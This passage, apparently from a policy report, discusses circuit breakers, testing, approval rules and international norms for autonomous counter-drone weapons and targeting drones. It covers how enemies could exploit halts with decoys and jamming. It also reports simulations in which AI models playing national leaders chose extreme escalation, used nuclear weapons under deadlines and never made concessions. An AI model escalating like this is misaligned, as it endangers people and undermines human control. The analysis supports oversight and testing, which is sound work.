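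The formula underestimates how often the breaker would trip falsely. Drones tend to arrive in bunches, so a real force would see busy minutes more often than the table shows. The designer should set the threshold from records of real raids where they exist.

A slower fault is harder to catch. If it adds only three wrong engagements a minute, the average rises to five, and a breaker set at 10 takes about half an hour to trip. By then the guns have made more than 90 wrong engagements. Adding a second count over ten minutes helps, because healthy guns average 20 engagements in that time and faulty guns average 50. A threshold of 40 would catch the fault more than nine times in ten and trip falsely about once in four months.

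These results depend on counting all twenty guns together. A healthy gun averages one engagement every ten minutes, and the worse fault raises that to six every ten minutes. If each gun counted only its own engagements and stopped at three in a minute, it would have about a 2 percent chance of catching the fault in any given minute. The shared count needs a working data link, so a gun that loses the link should switch to having its own crew approve each shot.

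### When a real attack looks like a fault

If the guns are working properly but the enemy sends ten extra drones a minute, they should make 12 engagements a minute, as many as in the faulty case. A breaker that measures only the engagement rate will trip just as often, and it will stop the guns when they are most needed.

If mass attacks come once a month and the fault appears once a year, 12 out of 13 such surges will be real attacks. Large attacks are a serious prospect. CUAS Hub's *Think tank warns US is unprepared for mass drone threats* describes a CNAS tabletop exercise in which American forces in Japan and the Philippines struggled against sustained Chinese drone strikes. An enemy who knew the threshold could also deliberately trip the breaker by launching a dozen cheap decoys a minute, then send the armed drones once the guns had stopped.

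The breaker therefore has to measure something that differs between an attack and a fault. It could, for example, count the engagements that a separate radar can't confirm. Suppose that radar normally misses one real target in 20, and the breaker trips at four unconfirmed engagements in a minute.

| Situation | Unconfirmed engagements per minute | Chance of tripping in a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.1 | About one false trip in six months |
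| Mass attack | 0.6 | 0.3 percent |
| Fault adding ten wrong engagements | 10.1 | 99 percent |
| Mass attack with the second radar jammed | 3.6 | 48 percent |

This breaker is far better than one based on the rate alone, unless the enemy jams the second radar. In the last row, jamming makes that radar miss 30 percent of real targets, and the breaker trips in almost half of all minutes. A mass attack and heavy jamming are likely to happen together, so testers should use trials that combine them to set the threshold. Using a different type of radar for the second one would make it harder to jam both, but would cost more.

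### War has no referee

A financial exchange can stop all traders at once, so none of them gains from the halt. Scharre points out that war has no arbiter who can call "time out". A side that stopped its guns would still face the other side's drones.

Prices recovered after the five-second trading pause of 2010 because other people started buying, even though the faulty program kept running. A pause may not work the same way for weapons. If a gun's own software is at fault, nobody else's actions will offset its mistakes, and it will resume making them after five seconds unless someone intervenes. A very short pause could still help when two systems that are working properly get caught in a loop, each reacting to the other.

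Financial traders also try to exploit one another's programs, and circuit breakers haven't ended sudden market crashes. Scharre reports that exchanges tripped more than 1,000 of them on one day in August 2015. Halting a military force is riskier than halting trading, because an enemy who exploits the halt may destroy the force rather than just take money.

### China's four-day breaker

Even when a central authority enforces it, a halt can speed up what it is meant to slow down. On 4 January 2016 China introduced a stock-market circuit breaker based on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. A 5 percent move in the index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day.

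China's stock index fell 5 percent on the circuit breaker's first day, triggering a halt. When trading resumed, investors rushed to sell before a second halt locked them in, and losses reached 7 percent within seven minutes, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). On 7 January the market closed after 14 minutes of trading, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016). The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

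A spokesman for the regulator said that the breaker's "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", though it was not the main reason for the slump. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) also quotes analysts and investors who thought the thresholds were too low and too close together. China's were two percentage points apart, while the American ones are six and seven points apart. US regulators raised their own thresholds in 1998 because of a similar concern that early halts might set off panic selling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*.

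The Chinese case is better evidence that a looming halt changes behaviour than that it causes a crash, because share prices might have fallen as far without the breaker. A halt on military systems could have a similar effect through their commanders, who might fear being locked in. A commander who knows that two more engagements will shut down the guns could rush to fire at a doubtful target, or hold back from a real one. If two rivals had agreed on a halt that froze their forces in place, each would have a reason to grab ground just before it. A military breaker should therefore leave a wide gap between its first step and a full stop, and the first step should remove little that people would rush to use beforehand.

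### Halting alone, slowing down and calling the other side

The lack of a referee to halt both sides matters less when the danger comes from a force's own weapons. If its guns are shooting at friendly helicopters, the force should stop them whether or not the enemy stops firing, and it can trip the circuit breaker without anyone else's consent. It loses the guns' protection while they are halted.

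Some experts think one-sided restraint is worthwhile even against a rival's machines. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports on a tabletop wargame by CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution, set six years in the future in a South China Sea crisis where the United States and China had both deployed large uncrewed forces. The participants concluded that Washington and its allies should adopt safety rules for these vehicles even if China refused. Tom Shugart, who convened the game, argued that the United States would give up little, since it would probably program its vehicles that way anyway, and that at least one side would then not be adding to the confusion. But the game was about rules for avoiding collisions and clashes, and a military gives up much less by keeping its distance than by ceasing fire.

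How much a halt weakens a force also depends on what weapons it can still use. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability fundamentally depends on second-strike capabilities, meaning the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. On a smaller scale, a force can halt suspect guns if it has others in reserve, but will be tempted to let them run if it doesn't.

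Slowing down costs less than stopping. US markets have a graded measure of their own, called "Limit Up-Limit Down", which blocks trades in a stock after a large, sudden price move. The guns could work in steps too:

1. At 8 engagements a minute, a person has to approve any target that the second radar can't confirm.
2. At 12 a minute, a person has to approve every target.
3. At four unconfirmed engagements in a minute, or one attack near a friendly aircraft, the guns stop.

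An operator who needs ten seconds per target can approve six a minute, so two operators could keep up with a mass attack of 12 targets in a minute, with no time to spare. If a fault made the software mislabel targets, the operators could reject them, but only if their screens showed something other than the software's label.

A government could use a hotline to tell the other side that an attack was a malfunction. Scharre doubts how useful such a call would be. During the Soviet false alarm of 1983, Moscow could have phoned Washington to ask whether it had launched missiles, but Washington would have said no whether or not it had. A circuit breaker could make the message easier to believe, because the caller could say that its drones had malfunctioned and would stop within a minute, and the other side could see whether they did. An attacker could still use a short pause as a trick, so this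 would help most between rivals who both want to avoid a war.

### Wargames of automated escalation

Nobody has seen a flash war, so the evidence comes from games and simulations. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve, so a commander who wants to look determined may switch off a circuit breaker. RAND calls the work exploratory, and one game can show that such escalation is conceivable but not how likely it is.

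*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), a larger experiment, examined how people handle a single accident. In it, 214 national security experts played in 48 teams as advisers to the US president. An American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training, but neither had a detectable effect on the teams' choices.

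In the second round, the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members, regardless of what the team had recommended. The teams' responses then depended on whether China seemed to want to escalate. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect of accuracy or training. Still, its results are a reason for engineers to set limits from test data before a crisis, since advisers may not adjust for a poor weapon during one.

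In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three AI models took the place of leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, with both sides choosing their moves at the same time. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen move with a more aggressive one. Only the player whose move was changed knew it was an accident, so opponents couldn't tell it from deliberate escalation. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the crises. Two of the three moves to all-out nuclear war were accidents, although the models had already chosen extreme actions. No model made a concession, even when it was losing.

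In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 rarely used tactical nuclear weapons when play was open-ended but used them in every game with a deadline. A scheduled halt is also a deadline, so this result fits what happened in China. However, the deadline games also had different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. The models were also playing national leaders, and the results may have little bearing on software that aims guns.

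A halt may also look like weakness. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the team playing China attacked Taiwan's outlying islands when it faced an AI-led American council that had signalled restraint. It backed down when it faced a human council that seemed more ready to fight. The China team were Americans, who may have guessed wrongly how Chinese leaders would react.

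Another weakness of simulations with AI models is that a model often gives different answers to the same question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models each nuclear-policy question five times. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases. A single simulated crisis is therefore weak evidence of what a model would do next time.

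None of these studies compared forces with and without a circuit breaker. A test team could do so by simulating the same battle thousands of times with the breaker on and off, with faults in some runs and mass attacks in others, and counting both the friendly aircraft lost and the enemy drones that got through.

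## Deciding to field a system and checking it afterwards

After testing, someone with authority has to decide whether troops may use the weapon. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 gives that decision to senior Pentagon officials for some autonomous weapons and leaves the rest to the ordinary process for buying equipment. It also sets duties that last as long as the weapon is in service, because an approval covers only the software, targets and conditions the officials considered.

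### Two approvals

The Department of Defense applies its rules for autonomous weapons to any weapon that has an autonomous mode. A drone that normally attacks only with an operator's approval, but may choose its own targets for ten minutes after losing its link, therefore needs two senior approvals.

The first review comes before formal development, once the preliminary design is finished. Three people must agree: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking American officer. They check that the design lets people exercise judgment over the use of force, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for the risk to anything that isn't a target. They also need to see a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

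The second review comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. Plans are no longer enough at this stage, so the officials must verify that tests covered realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do, and that trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions off. Someone must be ready to monitor changes in the environment, the data and the way troops use the weapon. Developers must also have shown that they can reprogramme the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

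"Fielding" covers any operational use but not tests, exercises or experiments, so a service can't avoid the second review by using a drone in combat as a prototype. The directive still sets no acceptable failure rate, but it requires the under secretary for research to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

The exemptions depend on what a weapon attacks, what it protects and whether anyone supervises it.

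| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a radar the pilot chose | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed warship against missiles | No | It shoots at equipment to protect people aboard |
| The same gun, set to fire at people climbing aboard | Yes | The exemption covers only equipment as a target |
| Supervised gun that defends an uncrewed boat against drones | No | A separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles |
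| Jammer that picks out drones and disables them without physical force | No | It is non-lethal and affects only equipment |
| Drone that hunts vehicles after its link drops | Yes | It attacks, and nobody supervises it |

The exempt weapons still need testing, operator training and a legal review. Exempting defensive guns makes sense, since militaries have decades of experience with them. But a new missile-defence battery much like Patriot could also qualify for the exemption if operators supervised it. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, which is a good reason to give such a battery further review.

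The directive does not cover software that only recommends targets. If officials adopted the wider definition that CSIS proposes, much of this software would still not need the senior review, because the directive classes a weapon that finds and ranks targets as semi-autonomous if an operator selects them. The change would affect testing more, since the directive's test rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons.

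When there is an urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review. Directive 3000.09 sets no time limit on a waiver. The weapon must still be tested and undergo a legal review, although a team in a hurry may do both less thoroughly. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, legislative text in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, provides for telling Congress about these waivers.

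### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States never joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The Department of Defense requires a review whenever a service buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

Lawyers reviewing a rifle can judge most of what matters from its design, such as whether the bullet causes needless suffering and whether a soldier can aim it at other soldiers. To review a drone that recognises targets, they also need test results, because its error rate can depend on where it is used. If it wrongly attacks one civilian vehicle in 10,000 in open desert but one in 50 in a town, it might be lawful in the desert and indiscriminate in the town. The lawyers' opinion should therefore state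 the operating envelope they relied on. Their review doesn't approve any particular attack, so the commander still has to weigh the expected civilian harm each time.

### The British rules

The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 covers AI throughout the armed forces, not only in weapons, and requires each major defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Version 1.1, from November 2024, uses the standard of "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army professional journal. In its wider policy, Britain promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", which combines the campaigners' phrase with the American idea that the right level of involvement varies.

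A policy that applies to AI, as Britain's does, covers targeting software without any argument over whether it is a weapon. But a gun can select and attack targets using simple fixed rules that such a policy would not count as AI. Britain relies on its ordinary safety rules and Article 36 reviews for those weapons. The American test covers the gun but not software that only recommends targets.

### Records and near misses

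The Department of Defense requires programmes to collect data after a system is fielded and to watch for changes that call for more testing. Commanders must use a weapon in line with its testing, training and approval. A gun that was exempt from senior review because it fires only at incoming drones can't be used against people without new approval. Troops who find a new use for a weapon therefore need someone who can quickly tell them whether it is allowed, or they will try it without approval.

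A useful log would record the software version, the image the software used, the label it assigned, its confidence in that label, the state of the link, and the time of every order. Without the version number, investigators can't tell whether a mistake was a one-off or came from a fault that 400 other drones share. A Pentagon software instruction that took effect in September 2026 helps a little by requiring teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and main datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Single-use drones destroy their logs on impact. They can transmit the logs beforehand, but not under jamming, so the missing logs will mostly be from attacks that no operator could see.

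The directive doesn't set up a central register of incidents and near misses. A near miss is a wrong attack that an operator or a run-time monitor stopped in time, and near misses can reveal a fault long before anyone dies. Suppose a fleet encounters 500 friendly or civilian vehicles a month, with a wrong attack once in 10,000 encounters and a near miss once in 500. That is one wrong attack every 20 months and one near miss a month. If a bad update makes both ten times as common, the chance of a wrong attack in the first month is still only 39 percent, so officers who count only attacks will probably see no sign of trouble. But the fleet should have about ten near misses that month. A rule that requires an investigation after five near misses in one month would catch the fault 97 percent of the time and give a false alarm about once in 23 years.

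This rule works only if crews report near misses. If they report one in five, it catches the fault in the first month about 5 percent of the time. Crews who expect blame will report fewer, so the weapon should log near misses automatically, and a unit that doesn't discipline operators should investigate them.

### Which update needs which retest

The Department of Defense requires teams to test changes made to a weapon after its first operational trials, to make sure critical safety features still work. Testers should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible, and look for new operating states. A drone's operating states might be searching, attacking and returning. A state transition matrix lists which states can follow each state.

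An update can be dangerous even if it adds no new states. For example, it might let the drone switch from returning to attacking when its link comes back. Both states existed before, but the new transition between them could reactivate an old attack order. Under the directive, changes to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system.

A new senior review is necessary when the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. Officials have to judge how much is too much. For the drone, a sensible team might sort updates like this:

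| Update | Retest | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| New layout for the operator's screen | Operators look for planted wrong targets | Unlikely |
| Recognition model retrained for the same targets | All recorded encounters, then live trials where results changed | Depends on what the first approval covered |
| Attacks allowed after the link returns | Whole system, with jamming | Probably |
| Supply trucks added as targets | Full campaign for trucks, and a legal review | Yes |
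| Move from desert to towns | Full campaign in towns, and a legal review | Yes |

### An updated recognition model

Suppose enemy crews start draping nets over their tanks, and the drone misses half of the netted tanks. The developer retrains the model on pictures of netted tanks, and the new version finds 90 percent of them. The limit on wrong attacks is still one in 1,000 encounters with friendly or civilian vehicles. These figures are illustrative.

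The test team first runs both versions on 20,000 recorded encounters with friendly and civilian vehicles. It looks at the total errors and at which encounters each version got wrong.

| Wrong attacks | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| On 140 farm trucks with nets over their loads | 0 | 7 |
| On the other 19,860 vehicles | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 10 |

Version 2 appears slightly better in the totals, but it attacks one farm truck in 20, apparently because it has learned to associate nets with tanks. Such trucks make up 0.7 percent of the recordings. If they made up 5 percent of encounters at harvest time, the overall rate would be about 26 wrong attacks in 10,000, well over the limit of ten.

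The developer could restrict version 2 to places without farm traffic, or retrain it with pictures of farm trucks. Suppose it retrains, and version 3 makes no errors on the 140 recorded trucks. If the developer used those recordings to fix the fault, the team needs new trucks for a fair test. If trucks make up 5 percent of encounters and other errors stay as rare as before, version 3 can wrongly attack up to 1.7 percent of the trucks and stay within the limit. Ruling out a higher rate with 95 percent confidence takes about 175 live passes without a failure, instead of the 2,995 needed to test the whole claim.

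That saving depends on the recordings being accurate in every other respect. The cameras made them while version 1 was steering, so the team also has to run version 3 in a simulator, where its own choices affect what it sees next.

It is also easy to forget to recheck a model's confidence scores and speed after retraining. Retraining can change what a confidence score means. If version 1 was right 99 times in 100 when it reported 90 percent confidence, and version 3 is right 90 times in 100 at the same score, then every alarm and attack threshold based on that score needs resetting. The new model may also run more slowly on the drone's processor, which could leave less time for an abort.

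The commander can then release version 3 to 20 of the 1,000 drones, with an operator approving every target, and compare their near misses with those of the rest. The drones should still carry version 1 so that crews can go back to it. The commander may resist going back, because version 1 misses half the tanks under netting.

The need for a new senior review of this update could be argued either way, because the targets haven't changed but the enemy's countermeasures and the model have. Officials could avoid the argument by stating in the first approval which kinds of retraining it covers and the test results an updated model must achieve.

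### What the auditors found

*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditor, examines how closely AI projects follow the Pentagon's principles. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The ten projects include target recognition for the Army's planned XM30 fighting vehicle and software that lets air and sea drones from different makers work together, according to Report's *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026). Officials counted 378 AI projects across the department in February.

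The auditors asked ten officials about a 2021 memo's six "responsible AI" tenets, which encourage oversight, verification and monitoring during use. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Six had identified risks in using their project in operations.

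These answers are worrying, but they don't show that four projects in ten break a rule. The tenets come from a memo and aren't binding, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told the reporter. Some projects were at an early stage, and several aren't weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) also notes that the auditors call the small sample of ten nongeneralizable. Even if they had picked the ten at random, three answers of "don't know" would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. Still, a team has to plan for the sensors, data links and staff that monitoring needs, so an official who doesn't know about monitoring probably doesn't have a plan for it.

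Some officials described practical obstacles. A Marine Corps official said the tools for responsible AI weren't available on classified networks, and an Air Force official said companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. Legal reviewers and test teams would also face the second problem.

The office that should help had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and didn't expect to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council for sharing solutions across the department didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, the department hadn't completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and address the staffing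 gap, but hadn't carried them out by 22 October.

Hegseth's 2025 staff cuts at DOT&E, the operational test office, affect weapons more directly. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 90 programmes came off the office's oversight list after the order. Some had been cancelled or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds that a halt to a support contract disrupted the staff's access to test data for about two months. Staff also feared that the services could use a fast-track buying route to avoid some operational tests. Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing whichever route a service takes, but someone still has to notice when the testing is inadequate.

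### A year of orders to move faster

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI first" force and sets new timelines for development. It also says responsible AI should use models free from company policies that limit lawful military uses, according to GAO.

In a June memorandum, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, but no revision appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The update must be consistent with a policy of faster adoption, reliable and controllable systems, and accountability through the chain of command, which could make the directive either stricter or looser.

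Under the memorandum, no company may be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The ban on unannounced changes supports retesting, since a test team can't check an update it doesn't know about. The ban on disabling rules out a remote off switch held by the vendor and leaves stopping the system to the military. That is defensible, because an enemy who broke into the company could use the switch too, but it makes the military's own stop controls more important. The White House also asked for standard test methods within 120 days and for an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

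On 28 September, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons and sensors. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk, put any refusal in writing, and accept relevant test data from other services, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If officials don't act on a request within 30 days, the unit that made it must notify Hegseth's office. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. A service can't repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk", according to the release in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November, Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth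 issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

Much of this is sensible, since two services that buy the same gun for the same job gain little by repeating the paperwork. The rule on repeat reviews is riskier for learned software, because a team often has to test an update to find out whether it creates a new risk. Version 2 of the drone's model would have looked like a routine improvement until someone compared its errors on farm trucks. A safer rule would treat every retrained model as a material change until it passed a standard set of automated tests, which might take hours instead of months.

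Two days after signing the memo, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply drones and robots for all the services, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. It is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Such a command needs legislation, but the planners wrote that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single headquarters could give every drone the same log format and retest rules, which would make faults easier to trace. But because its mission is to build and adapt quickly, it would be a poor judge of its own updates.

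### When delay costs lives

Hegseth argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". For defences against drones, that can be literally true. Suppose a new gun would save two soldiers a month at a base, and three more months of tests would reveal whether it has a fault that makes it shoot down a friendly helicopter with 12 people aboard. During those tests, six soldiers would die whom the gun would have saved. If the chance of the fault is p, and troops would discover it only after losing one helicopter, fielding the gun now would kill 12p people on average. Waiting is better only if p is above one half.

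There are usually options between fielding a weapon everywhere now and waiting for tests to finish, though. The commander could field the gun now at bases that helicopters don't use, or require an operator to approve each shot when a helicopter is nearby, while the tests continue. Hegseth's memo provides for such interim and conditional approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. The argument for speed is weaker for weapons that search for targets in towns, because troops can often use an older weapon in the meantime and civilians bear much of the risk.

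Critics say the Pentagon is cutting back on checks as it speeds up its adoption of AI. In September, the Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote of their "growing concern" that agencies had put adoption ahead of governance. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as AI that works in operations, because troops need to know a system's limits to use it well. On that view, testing saves time that a force would otherwise lose when its soldiers don't trust their weapons.

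Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 rewrite of Directive 3000.09, is less worried about the coming revision because he expects the military to want reliable weapons. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he said he would still like Congress to write human judgment over the use of force into law. A defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive's text doesn't support that, because it sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack without further intervention by an operator.

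### The Senate's draft rules

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. The weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safes that allow manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A new repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would fill the largest gap in the directive. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

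The draft defense bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on that responsibility. The draft would also require the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so the committee isn't trying to slow the technology down.

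Much of the wording follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Coons and Reed. Under the bill, approvals would expire after three years, and the weapon would then need another review. This is useful because many small updates can add up to a different weapon without any one of them triggering a review. The bill also covers AI software that supports operations, so some targeting tools would need review for the first time.

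In other ways the Coons-Reed bill is looser than the directive. Under the bill, the under secretary for research and engineering would do the reviews and consult the vice chairman only before fielding, while the directive requires three officials to agree each time. The bill's exemptions would also be broader. It would exempt a supervised gun that shoots down incoming missiles from both its reviews and its testing rules, while the directive exempts the gun from senior review but not from testing rules. The directive would still apply to the gun, but the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

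The bill also has an exception for weapons that nobody continuously monitors. The defence secretary would have to find, after a review, that the weapon is safer and more reliable for its job than the supervised alternatives, and then notify Congress. Any of the congressional defence committees could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. The standard is sensible in principle because it compares the weapon with what troops would otherwise use. But committee members would need good test data to challenge the secretary's finding. Both the bill and the committee draft make DOT&E responsible for ensuring proper tests, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

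None of this is law yet. The committee approved its defence bill by 18 votes to 9, but a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed in July. The House passed its own version that month by 216 to 212. By mid-November, committee staff were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). A provision to authorise the new drone command was among the unresolved differences, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes its prospects as doubtful. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democratic committee leaders would then start again, with Reed in line to chair the Senate committee.

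## Voluntary standards drafted and signed so far

The bills before Congress would bind only the American armed forces. Groups of states have also tried to agree on standards for many militaries. The standards that cover military AI and autonomous weapons are all voluntary norms, which states say they will follow but are not legally bound by.

Most of these documents include promises of testing and of some way to switch a weapon off. One way to judge such a promise is to ask whether an outsider, such as a rival government or an aid agency, could tell if a military had kept it.

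### Who has accepted what

NATO's defence ministers adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021, as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. Reliability covers testing, and governability covers intervening when a system does not behave as intended. All 32 current allies are supposed to apply the principles in their own forces, but they need not say publicly how they do so.

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and revised it that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Japan, South Korea and most NATO members, but not China, Russia or India. Endorsing states say they will carry out ten measures, announce their commitment and release "appropriate information" about their progress. Each government decides what information is appropriate, and nobody checks what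 it releases.

The Netherlands and South Korea began the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. At The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, backed a short call to action. A similar number backed a longer *Blueprint for Action* in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed *Pathways to Action*, and neither China nor the United States did, Reuters reported. Russia signed none of the three. The change of government in Washington may explain the American absence in 2026 better than the increasing detail of the documents.

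The UN talks in Geneva include all three. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also contains the mine protocol. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on a draft that he revised after each round of comments. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is the most detailed official draft on autonomous weapons.

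### Promises to test

NATO members promise to test a system's safety, security and robustness within well-defined uses and throughout its life, partly through NATO or national certification. The Political Declaration has almost the same clause, with the words "appropriate and rigorous" added. It also says that states should make sure critical safety features have not degraded in systems that keep learning in service. In Seoul, governments agreed only to keep discussing measures such as rigorous testing protocols.

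Under the December draft from Geneva, states should test and evaluate weapons, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments", so that people understand what the weapons can do, where they fail and what effects they will have in different circumstances. States should also train commanders and operators in those limits. A military that tested a drone thoroughly but withheld the results from its crews would satisfy NATO's clause but not this one.

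Delegates argued about the word "simulations". The Chair explained in one United Nations transcript that drafters had adjusted the language over time to limit testing to simulations, so that battlegrounds would not become testing grounds. That aim is sensible, but a literal reading of the limit would exclude trials on a test range, which testers need to check the simulator.

The Chair admitted it was still unclear what makes a simulation realistic. Mexico wanted to keep the word "realistic" because tests should reflect the unpredictability of combat, according to United Nations records of the debate on 2 September. It would also accept a reference to "representativeness", which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had proposed. Representativeness is more exact, because a representative set of tests would contain each condition about as often as a war does. But nobody knows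 those frequencies before a war, so two honest test teams could disagree about whether a simulation was representative.

NATO, the Declaration and the Geneva draft set no failure rate, number of trials or level of confidence, so a military could call its testing rigorous whether it flew 20 trials or 3,000.

### Promises to switch weapons off

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted a principle that its AI should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people should be able to disengage or deactivate systems showing unintended behaviour. NATO used nearly the same words a year later. The first version of the Political Declaration also used nearly the same words, under which states should design and engineer these abilities into their systems.

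The November 2023 revision is weaker. States should now have "appropriate safeguards", such as the ability to respond to unintended behaviour, and deactivation is only an example of a response. A drone that nobody could call off would clearly have failed to comply with the first version, but under the revision its owner could say that grounding the rest of the fleet was the response.

The December draft from Geneva is more concrete. Under it, states should ensure that someone can deactivate these weapons "in a timely manner", that the weapons can destroy, neutralise or deactivate themselves, or both. The mine protocol defines self-destruction, self-neutralisation and self-deactivation.

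Because of the "and/or", the clause does not guarantee a stop control. A single-use drone with no radio link complies if its battery eventually runs out, even if nobody can stop it in the 40 minutes before that. This may be unavoidable, because a stricter clause would ban any weapon that has to work under jamming. "Timely" is also open to interpretation. The gun in the earlier time budget took 32 seconds to stop and engaged six more targets in the meantime, and its owner might still call that timely.

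Other clauses in the draft say that states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". These restrictions would limit the damage without anyone having to react. The cap on engagements is the closest thing to a circuit breaker in any of these documents, but it applies to a weapon or an operation. NATO, the Declaration and the Geneva draft all lack a provision for halting every weapon that shares a fault.

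States should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". If an operator sends a drone to hunt tanks in a four-square-kilometre area for ten minutes, the software may choose its own route, but it may not search for another five minutes or add supply trucks to its targets. A harder case is a drone that keeps learning in flight and comes to associate camouflage nets with tanks. It has in effect started hunting farm trucks with nets over their loads, although its order still specifies only tanks. A designer can prevent this by freezing the recognition model before launch.

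### What survived in Geneva

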